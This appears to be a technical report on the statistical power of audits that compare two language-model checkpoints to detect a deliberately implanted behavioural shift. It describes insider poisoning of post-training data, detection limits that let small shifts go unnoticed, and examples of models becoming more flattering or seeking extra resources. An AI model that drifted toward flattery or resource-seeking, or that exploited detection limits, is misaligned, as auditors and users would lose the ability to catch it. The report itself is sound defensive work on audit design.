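# Statistical power for detecting a deliberate behavioral shift between two model checkpoints

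## What a checkpoint comparison tests

A checkpoint comparison is a statistical test of whether a language model's behavior changed between two saved versions. An auditor puts the same questions to both versions, scores the answers and compares the averages. This report concerns deliberate changes, such as when someone with access to the training secretly makes the later version flatter its users more or give worse advice. The test's power is the probability that it detects such a change if one was made. Power rises with the size of the change and the number of questions, and it falls as other sources of variation in the scores increase.

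Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training gives it broad knowledge of language and the world, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions, specialize in tasks and behave helpfully (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025). *WildTrace* (2026) describes the three usual post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate well-crafted answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward signal reinforces those that score well. People choose the answers, preferences and rewards, so anyone who can alter these can alter the model's behavior.

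A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Checkpoint A is the earlier version, and checkpoint B is the later one, produced by further post-training of A. The auditor assumes that A is trustworthy and tests B. If someone had already tampered with A, B would probably inherit the tampering, the two would score alike, and the comparison would not reveal it.

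A behavioral metric is a model's average score on a set of items that probe one behavior. For example, a self-interest metric in Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures whether a model declines resources or access beyond what its task needs. It uses 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and counts only a clear refusal of the extra resources as aligned. A change in such an average is a net change, since gains on some items offset losses on others. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama model on 2,000 exam questions and found a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Among the questions that had room to show a change, scores rose on 34% and fell on 28%.

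The person who alters the training is most likely an insider. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are concerned with employees with legitimate access whom a foreign service has recruited, or who act from ideology or a grievance. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle the training data directly. Most post-training data is private, so altering it mostly requires inside access, and they think companies probably vet it less strictly than the public text used for pre-training. Suppose such an insider has changed the data so that checkpoint B leans a certain way, and the auditor has A, B and a set of items. Banerjee and Aarne regard a broad political bias as the least worrying form of such tampering, because an evaluator can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on political topics. This is surely true of a strong bias,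 but detecting a lean of two percentage points can take thousands of prompts.

### The parts of a measured difference

Suppose an assistant answers medical questions, and the metric is its rate of harmful advice, the percentage of answers that a grader marks as harmful. The rate is 10% at checkpoint A and 12% at checkpoint B. The reviewers in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used a similar category, which included factually wrong or directly harmful guidance, missing safety warnings, and advice that is unsafe for the particular patient, such as an infant. The two rates are invented but plausible. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team evaluated 888 answers from four chatbots, all since superseded, and found that the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across the chatbots.

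The measured difference, D, is a sum of four terms:

D = U + S + R + E

U, the ordinary effect of the update, is the average change that the documented training from A to B would produce if nobody interfered. It is often nonzero. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training. In April 2025, an ordinary update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said that its offline evaluations before the launch, especially those of behavior, "generally looked good".

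S is the implanted shift, the further average change that someone caused on purpose. S can differ from D even without noise. A rise of two points could come from an implanted shift of two points on top of a harmless update, from a clumsy update that nobody tampered with, or from an implanted shift of four points, half of which the update's safety work cancelled.

R is run noise. B came from a single training run, and repeating that run with the same recipe and data but a different seed (the random number that fixes initialization and data order) would have produced a model with a somewhat different rate. The standard deviation of that rate across runs is τ. A adds nothing to R because B and any repeat run both start from A.

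E is evaluation noise, which comes from the choice of items, the sampling of answers and the grader. Kaplan gives the example of a study that reports a rise in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9%. Two rounds of testing on an unchanged model may also give different rates, and without knowing how much they differ, nobody can tell whether the rise is real.

Adding test items shrinks E but not R. R is in B's weights, along with U and S, so a larger test only measures the sum of those three more precisely.

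S is the average difference between training with the alteration and training without it. Altered data may well change what the model learns from the rest of the data, and S includes any such effect. The formula requires no assumptions about how training works.

### False positives, power and the minimum detectable effect

A test tries to reject a null hypothesis, which in the simplest case is that A and B have the same true rate. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a null hypothesis that allows some difference. They score each answer between 0 and 1, and their null hypothesis is that the two models' score distributions are no further apart than a tolerance ε. Setting ε to zero allows no change, which might suit a regulator who has certified A and can access B only through a public interface. A developer who expects every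 update to change the model's behavior slightly would set ε higher.

The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags a shift when the null hypothesis is true. The usual ceiling is 5%. An auditor can check the rate by comparing a model with itself. Richter and colleagues compared answers that the same model produced under different sampling seeds (the random numbers that determine which answer a model gives), and false alarms stayed below 5%. Kaplan calls this kind of check a null test.

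Power is the probability that a test detects a true shift of a given size. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true shift that the test detects with a stated power, here 80%.

Both depend on the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. If the true difference is zero, measured differences scatter around zero in a bell curve, and 5% of them land more than 1.96 standard errors away, half on each side. In a test with a 5% false-positive rate, a result is therefore significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

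Now suppose the true shift is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The bell curve sits centered on the threshold, half of the measured differences fall short of it, and the power is only 50%. To lift 80% of them over the threshold, the center has to move up by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Hence:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

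*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this expression for comparing language models. Evaluators of social programs also use it. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* gives the multiplier as 2.83, slightly above the 2.80 given by the normal distribution.

Suppose the medical assistant's auditor asks each checkpoint 2,000 independent questions, samples one answer to each, and treats the two rates as separate samples. Miller's standard error for a pass/fail rate p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.67 points for A and 0.73 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.99 points. The threshold for significance is 1.94 points, and the MDE is 2.77. With the standard error held at 0.99, the power against various true shifts is as follows:

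| True shift (points) | Probability that the test flags it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 2.77 (the MDE) | 80% |
| 4 | 98% |

A measured rise from 10% to 12% is thus just significant, although it is well below the MDE. This is possible because the MDE describes the test's design before any data come in, while the significance threshold applies to the result. MDRC's rule of thumb is that an estimate about 70% as large as the MDE is significant, which is the ratio of 1.96 to 2.8. An auditor who dismissed the two-point rise because it is smaller than the MDE of 2.77 points would be ignoring a valid warning.

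The table also shows that a test of this size misses a true shift of two points almost half the time, so a finding of no change is weak evidence that nothing happened. Kaplan recommends reporting, with every such finding, how large a change the data don't rule out. The upper end of a confidence interval is one such figure. If the auditor had measured a rise of only half a point, the 95% interval would still have reached up to about 2.4 points.

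Low power also inflates the estimated size of the shifts that a test correctly detects. When the true shift is one point, a measured rise must reach 1.94 points to be significant, so every significant rise is at least nearly double the true shift.

### Three questions behind one difference

"B gives more harmful advice than A" can answer three different questions, and the noise that matters is different for each.

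A comparison can test whether these two fixed checkpoints behave differently. Only evaluation noise counts here, because whatever U, S and R contributed is already part of B and will affect its users. With 2,000 questions per checkpoint, the answer for the medical assistant is yes, but the auditor has to decide what "behave" covers. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set, because only the wider claim includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. Patients will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark, so the auditor should test the wider claim for harmful advice. The standard error of 0.99 points already includes this uncertainty.

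*Is the difference larger than repeating the same recipe would produce?* To answer this, the auditor has to account for run noise as well as evaluation noise, and needs to know U, the average change that the recipe brings. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) explain in *The MultiBERTs* that a test on one checkpoint supports conclusions about that checkpoint, which may not hold for the procedure that made it. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds so that researchers could study the procedure.

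A case from medical imaging shows that these two questions can have different answers. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports two training runs, identical except for the seed, of a model that detects flaws in microscope slides. One of the resulting models falsely flagged 4.15% of clean material and the other 2.82%, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The models did behave differently, although nobody had changed the training recipe.

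The medical assistant could easily be in the same position. Suppose the auditor knew that the documented update leaves the rate at 10% on average, and that τ is one point. The standard error for this question is then √(0.99² + 1²), or 1.41 points. The same two-point rise is only 1.4 standard errors, which is short of the threshold, and the MDE grows to 3.9 points. In practice the auditor has to estimate U and τ from clean reruns, which repeat the training from A on trusted data with new training seeds, and a small number of reruns adds more uncertainty. The auditor cannot estimate τ from A and B alone, however many questions they ask. Dietterich (1998) found a similar limit in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. For algorithms that a researcher can run only once, only one of the tests he compared had an acceptable false positive rate.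 The test he recommended for measuring variation from the choice of training data needed ten runs.

A difference that clean reruns cannot explain suggests that something unusual happened in the training of B, but the cause could be a software fault or a mislabeled file. To attribute the change to one batch of data, the auditor has to vary only that batch. Sellam and colleagues describe a general design for testing interventions, which trains two models from each of several seeds, one with the intervention and one without, and compares them within each pair. The effect of the ordinary update, U, then cancels because both models receive that update. Any run noise the pair shares also cancels. The rest of the run noise remains, as does evaluation noise. Averaging over more pairs reduces the remaining run noise, while adding questions does not. A clear result would show that the batch raised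 the rate of harmful advice, but not that anyone intended it to.

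## Noise from questions, sampled answers and graders

Even with a perfect grader, a model's average score depends on which questions the auditor happened to choose and which answers the model happened to give. Miller separates these two sources. Each item has a long-run average score, x, which the model would reach if the auditor asked that item endlessly, and single answers scatter around x with a variance σ². If the auditor draws n items independently from a wider set of similar questions, the law of total variance gives

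Var(mean score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x), the item noise, measures how much the long-run averages differ between items. E[σ²], the sampling noise, is the average variance of answers to the same item.

For a pass/fail metric with one answer per item, the variances from item noise and sampling noise add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a harmful-advice rate of 10%. Any split between them is possible. The variance is all sampling noise if every medical question has a 10% chance of drawing harmful advice, and all item noise if one question in ten always draws harmful advice and the rest never do. An auditor who collects one answer per question cannot tell these cases apart.

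Asking each item K times and averaging the scores divides the sampling noise by K and leaves the item noise alone:

Var(mean score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Miller gives the example of a pass/fail test whose items have long-run average scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance from the choice of items is then 1/12 and the variance from sampling answers is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Sampling two answers per item reduces the total by one third, to 1/6, and sampling four reduces it by half, to 1/8. More answers can't bring the total below 1/12, so the reduction can't exceed two thirds.

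An auditor with plenty of good items should therefore use new ones before repeating old ones. In Miller's example, 500 items asked four times each give twice the variance of 2,000 items asked once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for new questions first and then for rewordings.

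If the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the auditor can use the probability the model assigns to it as the score instead of sampling answers. This removes the sampling noise entirely, but it doesn't work for most behavioral metrics, which are based on whole replies.

### Why repeats help more in a comparison

The two-thirds limit in Miller's example applies to one model's score. In a comparison, the auditor can ask both checkpoints the same items, which cancels much of the item noise because a question that draws harmful advice from A usually draws it from B too. The sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each checkpoint's answers are independent random draws. If A and B had the same long-run average on every item, the difference between their scores would be entirely sampling noise, and using ten answers per item instead of one would cut its variance to a tenth.

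Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured item noise and sampling noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same items, sampling noise in the difference between their scores usually exceeded item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from sampling.

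Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, which is the case closest to an audit. The standard error from tasks was only about a sixth of the one from sampling answers. Wang calculated that averaging 36 answers per task would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter of its size, so the test could detect a shift about a quarter as large.

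These figures come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not adjust for related questions. The figures may differ for flattery or refusal. An implanted shift that strongly affects a few items would also bring back some item noise, because the difference between A and B would vary from item to item.

### Why a lower temperature is not a remedy

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle each item has only one possible answer and there is no sampling noise.

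Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. Suppose the long-run averages of true/false items at temperature 1 are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets right the items it usually got right, and always gets the others wrong. The item noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total noise for a single answer at temperature 1, and the auditor can no longer reduce the total by averaging several answers per item. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this well. Sampling noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

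Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score. If the long-run averages in Miller's example range from 1/3 to 1, the mean score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. This is probably the more serious problem for an auditor. Suppose that, on one question, A gives harmful advice 10% of the time and B gives it 30% of the time. At temperature 0 both checkpoints will probably give the safe answer, so the comparison will miss a change that users would experience.

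Answers are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, the five replies to a request did not all get the same label for between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests. At temperature 0, this still happened for between 4.9% and 12.0%.

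Some of this instability comes from the three-way labels. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, which fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Instability also varied widely by topic. By Larsen's criterion, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm, so repeats help most on borderline requests.

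The flips at temperature 0 come partly from the grader and partly from the way computers run the models. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, traces the changes in order mainly to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. A busy server may answer the same question differently from an idle one. In 1,000 runs of one prompt, standard software produced 80 different answers and the lab's modified version produced one, according to a summary posted on OpenAI's user forum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

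Changing the hardware or batch size can shift scores substantially on small tests, even at temperature 0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at that temperature under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On the 500-question MATH500, it was about 1 point with the 16-bit format.

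*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these effects as shifts in token probabilities, which may also matter above temperature 0. Random shifts add to the sampling noise, but if A and B run on different hardware, the shifts could bias the comparison. The auditor should run both checkpoints on the same machines in the same number format, and mix their requests so that busy periods affect both equally.

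### Related questions

So far we have assumed that items are independent, but test sets often contain groups of related questions. Kaplan's self-interest metric, for example, has 180 prompts, which are six paraphrases of each of 30 questions. If a model does badly on one paraphrase, it will probably do badly on the other five, so the 180 scores carry less information than scores on 180 unrelated questions would.

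Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation takes every pair of items in the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the overall mean, and adds these products to the usual variance. If scores within a cluster rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller measured the size of the correction on Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error |
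|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

Variance is the square of the standard error, so a standard-error ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

For clusters of equal size m, where scores within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, and its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. At that correlation, Kaplan's 180 prompts would be worth about 75 independent ones. The true number may be lower, because paraphrases in one language are probably more alike than translations.

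Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. If an auditor asks 500 questions four times each, using 2,000 as the sample size makes the standard error too small, because only the 500 questions are independent. To compare two checkpoints, the auditor applies the clustered calculation to the differences between their scores.

### Graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so auditors often use a language model to score the answers. The effect of its mistakes depends on whether they are random, common to both checkpoints, or different for each.

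Larsen could isolate some of the grader's random mistakes because the models sometimes gave exactly the same reply to all five repeats of a request at temperature 0. The grader, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled these identical replies differently on 9 of 154 such requests for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1. The grader alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If such mistakes are independent from answer to answer, the variance they add shrinks as the auditor collects more answers.

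The medical assistant shows the effect of systematic mistakes. The true rates of harmful advice are still 10% at A and 12% at B, and the grader's error rates are invented:

| Grader | Measured at A | Measured at B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10.0% | 12.0% | +2.0 |
| Catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, for both checkpoints | 12.5% | 14.0% | +1.5 |
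| Same for A, but catches only 65% of B's harmful answers | 12.5% | 12.2% | −0.3 |

When the grader's error rates are the same for both checkpoints, the constant part of the bias, which comes from wrongly flagged answers, cancels in the difference. The measured difference is still only 75% of its true size (0.80 − 0.05), because the grader misses some of the additional harmful answers and would have wrongly flagged some of the safe answers they replaced. With 2,000 independent questions per checkpoint, grader errors raise the MDE from 2.77 points of true harm to about 4.0.

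The cancellation also requires the auditor to use the same grader for both checkpoints. Larsen had two graders label the same 35,005 replies. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 87.0% of them as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 80.4%. If an auditor graded A with Llama and B with Haiku, the measured refusal rate would fall by 6.6 points even if the model had not changed.

In the last row of the table, the grader misses more of B's harmful answers than of A's, perhaps because B writes more confidently. A true rise of two points then looks like a slight fall. Adding questions would make the auditor more certain of this wrong result.

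*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how often a grader's errors change between versions of a coding agent, a model that repairs software. Three grader models judged repairs from 20 pairs of successive versions, and automated tests showed whether each of those repairs worked. The grader's errors differed detectably between versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons. Simulated graders whose errors didn't depend on the version would have shown a detectable difference in only about 1% of comparisons. For one pair, the tests showed a drop of 0.4 points, while two of the graders' scores rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

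The graders also accepted more of the failed repairs by stronger agents, perhaps because those looked more convincing. Many of Li's pairs were upgrades to a new model, which probably change output style more than a small implanted shift would. The study is still good evidence that using the same grader for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) discusses a classical correction that estimates the grader's error rates from a small set of human-labeled answers. In the medical example, the auditor would subtract the 5% false-positive rate from the measured rate and divide by 0.75.

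The auditor needs labeled answers from both checkpoints. If they all come from A, the corrected rate for B in the last row is (12.2 − 5)/0.75, or 9.6%, which is 2.4 points too low. The uncorrected difference was wrong by 2.3 points, so the correction slightly increases the error. Li's graders typically accepted 40% to 66% of failed repairs, so their divisors were much smaller than 0.75, and applying the old version's error rates to the new version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a grader's error rates on one agent cannot in general be applied to another.

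The choice of grader also adds uncertainty that ordinary standard errors do not include. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political text, these standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and interactions between graders and particular items accounted for another 16.7%. On a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, nominal 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around one grader's judgments.

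Most of the variance that Messing found affects the level of a score, and a grader who is strict with both A and B does little harm to the difference between them. An auditor therefore shouldn't simply double or triple the standard error of a checkpoint comparison to account for it. A grader who is more lenient toward one model can seriously distort the difference, and Messing's decomposition doesn't measure that.

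### Estimating the noise from a pilot run

The auditor can estimate most of these components from a pilot on a few hundred items before running the full test. The procedure below combines Wang's estimators with Miller's clustering and some checks on the grader.

1. Draw about 400 items in the same way as for the full test. Ask both checkpoints each item five times, at the temperature that users will get, and score all the answers with the same grader.
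2. For each item and checkpoint, compute the variance of the five scores, dividing by four rather than five. Average over the items, and add the results for A and B. Call the sum W. It measures the sampling noise in the difference, including random grader mistakes and most inference noise.
3. For each item, subtract A's mean score from B's. Compute the variance of these differences across items, and subtract W/5. Call the result V, the item noise in the difference. If it comes out negative, use zero.
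4. Predict the standard error for n items with K answers each as √((V + W/K)/n).
5. If the items form clusters, compute the clustered and ordinary standard errors of the item differences from step 3, and multiply the prediction by their ratio.
6. Have the grader score a few hundred of the answers a second time. For a pass/fail metric, half of the share of answers whose score changes is the variance from random grader mistakes. If this is a large part of the sampling noise, grading each answer several times will help.
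7. Have two or three other grader models score the same answers. If they disagree strongly about the difference between B and A, some of them probably favor one checkpoint.
8. Ask experts to label a random sample of answers from each checkpoint without telling them which checkpoint wrote which, and compare the grader's error rates on the two samples.

The subtraction in step 3 is necessary because an average of five answers still contains sampling noise. When Wang skipped the subtraction on MATH500, the estimate of item noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

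Suppose the pilot for the medical assistant gives V = 0.01 and W = 0.12. With 2,000 independent items, the predicted standard error of the difference is 0.81 points with one answer per item and 0.41 points with five. The auditor could reduce it further by sampling more answers per item, but not below 0.22 points.

Step 8 takes the most work. Among 200 labeled answers from each checkpoint, only about 20 from A and 24 from B would be harmful. That is too few to distinguish a grader that catches 80% of A's harmful answers and 65% of B's from one that catches the same share of both. To detect that gap with 80% power, the auditor would need about 135 harmful answers from each checkpoint, and would have to label about 1,350 answers from A and more than 1,100 from B to get them.

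## Paired and unpaired tests and the items each needs

If both checkpoints answer the same questions, an auditor can use a paired test, which subtracts A's score from B's on each question and tests whether the average difference is zero. An unpaired test compares only the two averages, so the checkpoints can answer different questions. To detect a rise in the medical assistant's harmful advice from 10% to 12%, an unpaired test needs about 3,840 questions per checkpoint. A paired test needs about 1,160 shared questions if the checkpoints' scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.7.

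### Why pairing reduces the variance

Let s_A and s_B be the two checkpoints' scores on an item, and let u and v be the distances of these scores from each checkpoint's mean. The difference between the scores then lies v − u from the average difference, and the square of that is u² + v² − 2uv. Averaged over many items, u² becomes the variance of A's scores, v² becomes the variance of B's, and uv becomes their covariance. With n items, the variance of the measured difference is therefore

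Unpaired: (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B)) / n

Paired: (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n

The unpaired version has no covariance term because A and B answer different, randomly chosen questions. If A happens to draw difficult questions, its score drops while B's is unaffected, and the measured difference includes the entire drop. In the paired version, the covariance term removes the item noise that the checkpoints share.

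For the medical assistant, the two variances are 0.09 and 0.1056, which sum to 0.1956. A correlation of 0.7 makes the covariance 0.068, and subtracting it twice leaves 0.059, so the paired test has less than a third of the unpaired variance. In general, if two checkpoints have similar rates and their scores correlate at r, pairing multiplies the variance by about 1 − r.

Pairing makes the test less precise if the covariance is negative, meaning that A tends to do well on the items where B does badly. This is unlikely when one checkpoint was trained from the other.

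### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for the number of items that a paired test needs:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent items that both checkpoints answer.
- δ is the true shift that the auditor wants to detect, as a proportion (0.02 for two points).
- α is the false-positive rate. For a two-sided rate of 5%, z_{α/2} is 1.96.
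- β is the probability of missing a shift of size δ. For 80% power β is 0.20, and z_β is 0.84.
- ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the checkpoints' long-run average scores. It equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B).
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of single answers to the same item.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that the auditor samples per item from each checkpoint.

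The formula comes from solving the earlier rule, that the MDE is 2.8 standard errors, for n. At the usual settings the first factor is 2.8², or about 7.85. The pilot run described above estimates the other quantities, ω² as V and σ_A² + σ_B² as W.

Miller's first example assumes no sampling noise and an ω² of 1/9, and aims to detect a difference of three points. The formula gives 969 items, so Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Miller derives 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but these assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, because each variance is 1/12 and twice the covariance is also 1/12. With that value, 727 items would be enough. An ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

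Miller's other example has 198 items, the same ω² of 1/9, and a sampling variance of 1/6 for each model. Raising the number of answers per item from 1 to 10 lowers the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points by Miller's figures, or from 13.3 to 7.6 by the formula. With ω² corrected to 1/12, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so the correction slightly strengthens the case for sampling several answers per item.

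The medical assistant's pilot gave V = 0.01 and W = 0.12. To detect a two-point rise, the auditor needs about 2,550 items with one answer each, or 670 items with five answers each. The larger set requires fewer answers per checkpoint, about 2,550 compared with 3,340.

Wang gives a comparable calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. In an unpaired test with one answer per problem, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing while averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. These are significance thresholds, so the MDEs are about 1.4 times as large.

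Wang compared two training runs on software-repair tasks. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them, while a paired analysis found a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors. The averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than one saved model, but an auditor can get a similar gain for a single checkpoint by sampling several answers per task.

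### McNemar's test for pass/fail scores

When every score is pass or fail, a paired test reduces to counting the questions on which the two checkpoints score differently. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947. The table below shows typical counts for the medical assistant, with 1,160 shared questions, rates of 10% and 12%, and a correlation of 0.7.

| | B's answer harmful | B's answer safe |
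|---|---|---|
| **A's answer harmful** | 93 | 23 |
| **A's answer safe** | 46 | 998 |

The checkpoints got the same score on each of 1,091 questions, so the difference between their rates comes entirely from the other 69. If the checkpoints had the same true rate, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditor would expect about 35 in each direction.

McNemar's statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. If the true rates are equal, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at 5%. With counts of 46 and 23, the statistic is 23²/69, or 7.7. The exact version of the test computes the probability that 69 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 46 to 23, which is about 0.8%.

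In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used an exact McNemar test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model had made it less accurate, a problem much like an audit. They compared each altered version with the original on up to 25,282 questions. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, which stored some intermediate results in 8-bit numbers, accuracy fell by 0.79 points with a paired standard error of 0.19, strong evidence of a real fall. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the fall would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

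A large number of disagreements alone is not evidence of a shift in the average. Kübler and colleagues tested another 8-bit version whose score changed on 8.7% of questions, nearly the same share as the 9.0% for the version that got worse. Its average accuracy was practically unchanged because the gains and losses balanced. Even running the original model again, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. Disagreements also add noise, so the power to detect a true shift of a given size falls as the number of disagreements rises.

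Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided test because they were only looking for drops in accuracy. An auditor who only wants to know whether harmful advice increased could do the same, which would reduce the number of questions needed from 1,160 to about 910. The auditor has to choose the direction before seeing the results. A two-sided test is right for a metric such as political lean, where tampering could shift the score in either direction.

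Since agreements do not affect the result, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to produce a disagreement. They asked the original model each of 12,032 exam questions ten times and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these nearly halved the number of questions and kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements with two altered versions. This works well for detecting rounding errors, which mostly change answers where the model's choice was already close. It is much riskier when looking for tampering, because it would remove the questions that the medical assistant always answers safely at checkpoint A, and a deliberate change could have made some of those answers dangerous.

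### What determines the correlation

How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on the correlation between the checkpoints' scores. The table gives the number of shared questions needed to detect the rise from 10% to 12% when each checkpoint answers each question once.

| Correlation | Questions on which the checkpoints disagree | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6% | 3,840 |
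| 0.34 | 13.0% | 2,550 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 1,930 |
| 0.7 | 6.0% | 1,160 |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 395 |

The correlation in this example can be at most 0.90. The rates differ by two points, so the checkpoints must disagree on at least 2% of the questions, and the correlation is highest when all the disagreements go in the same direction.

Random answers usually impose a much lower limit. Suppose B is an exact copy of A and each gives one answer per question. If the variance of the scores is all sampling noise, the correlation is zero and pairing saves nothing. If it is all item noise, the copies agree on every question and the correlation is one. Between these extremes, the correlation between two copies is the share of the score variance that comes from differences between items:

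Maximum correlation = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²])

In Miller's example, where long-run averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is (1/12)/(1/4), or one third. Wang found across many tests that the paired variance with one answer per question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The unpaired variance would be about 2p(1 − p), so the typical correlation is about 0.5.

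In the medical assistant's pilot, W is 0.12, so sampling noise limits the correlation between the checkpoints' scores to about 0.39. The differences between items that V measures lower it to 0.34. A correlation of 0.7 would require either answers that are more repeatable than the pilot suggested or averaging several answers per question. Averaging five would raise the correlation to about 0.66.

A larger retraining lowers the correlation further, because the two models then differ on more items for reasons unrelated to tampering. Kübler and colleagues found that storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights as 4-bit numbers changed its scores on 12.6% of questions. Removing many of a related base model's weights and retraining the rest changed its scores on 21%.

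*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), a workshop paper, shows how much the correlation between two models' results affects the number of items needed. On a 12,032-question exam, two versions of a model called Calme differed by 1.2 points and had a correlation of 0.92, so detecting the difference takes about 1,700 questions. Two models from different families differed by more, 1.9 points, but their correlation was only 0.45, and detecting that difference takes about 5,790 questions. An auditor who compares B with the checkpoint just before a short round of post-training is probably closer to the Calme case, provided the answers are not too random.

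### Savings on public leaderboards, and a calculator error

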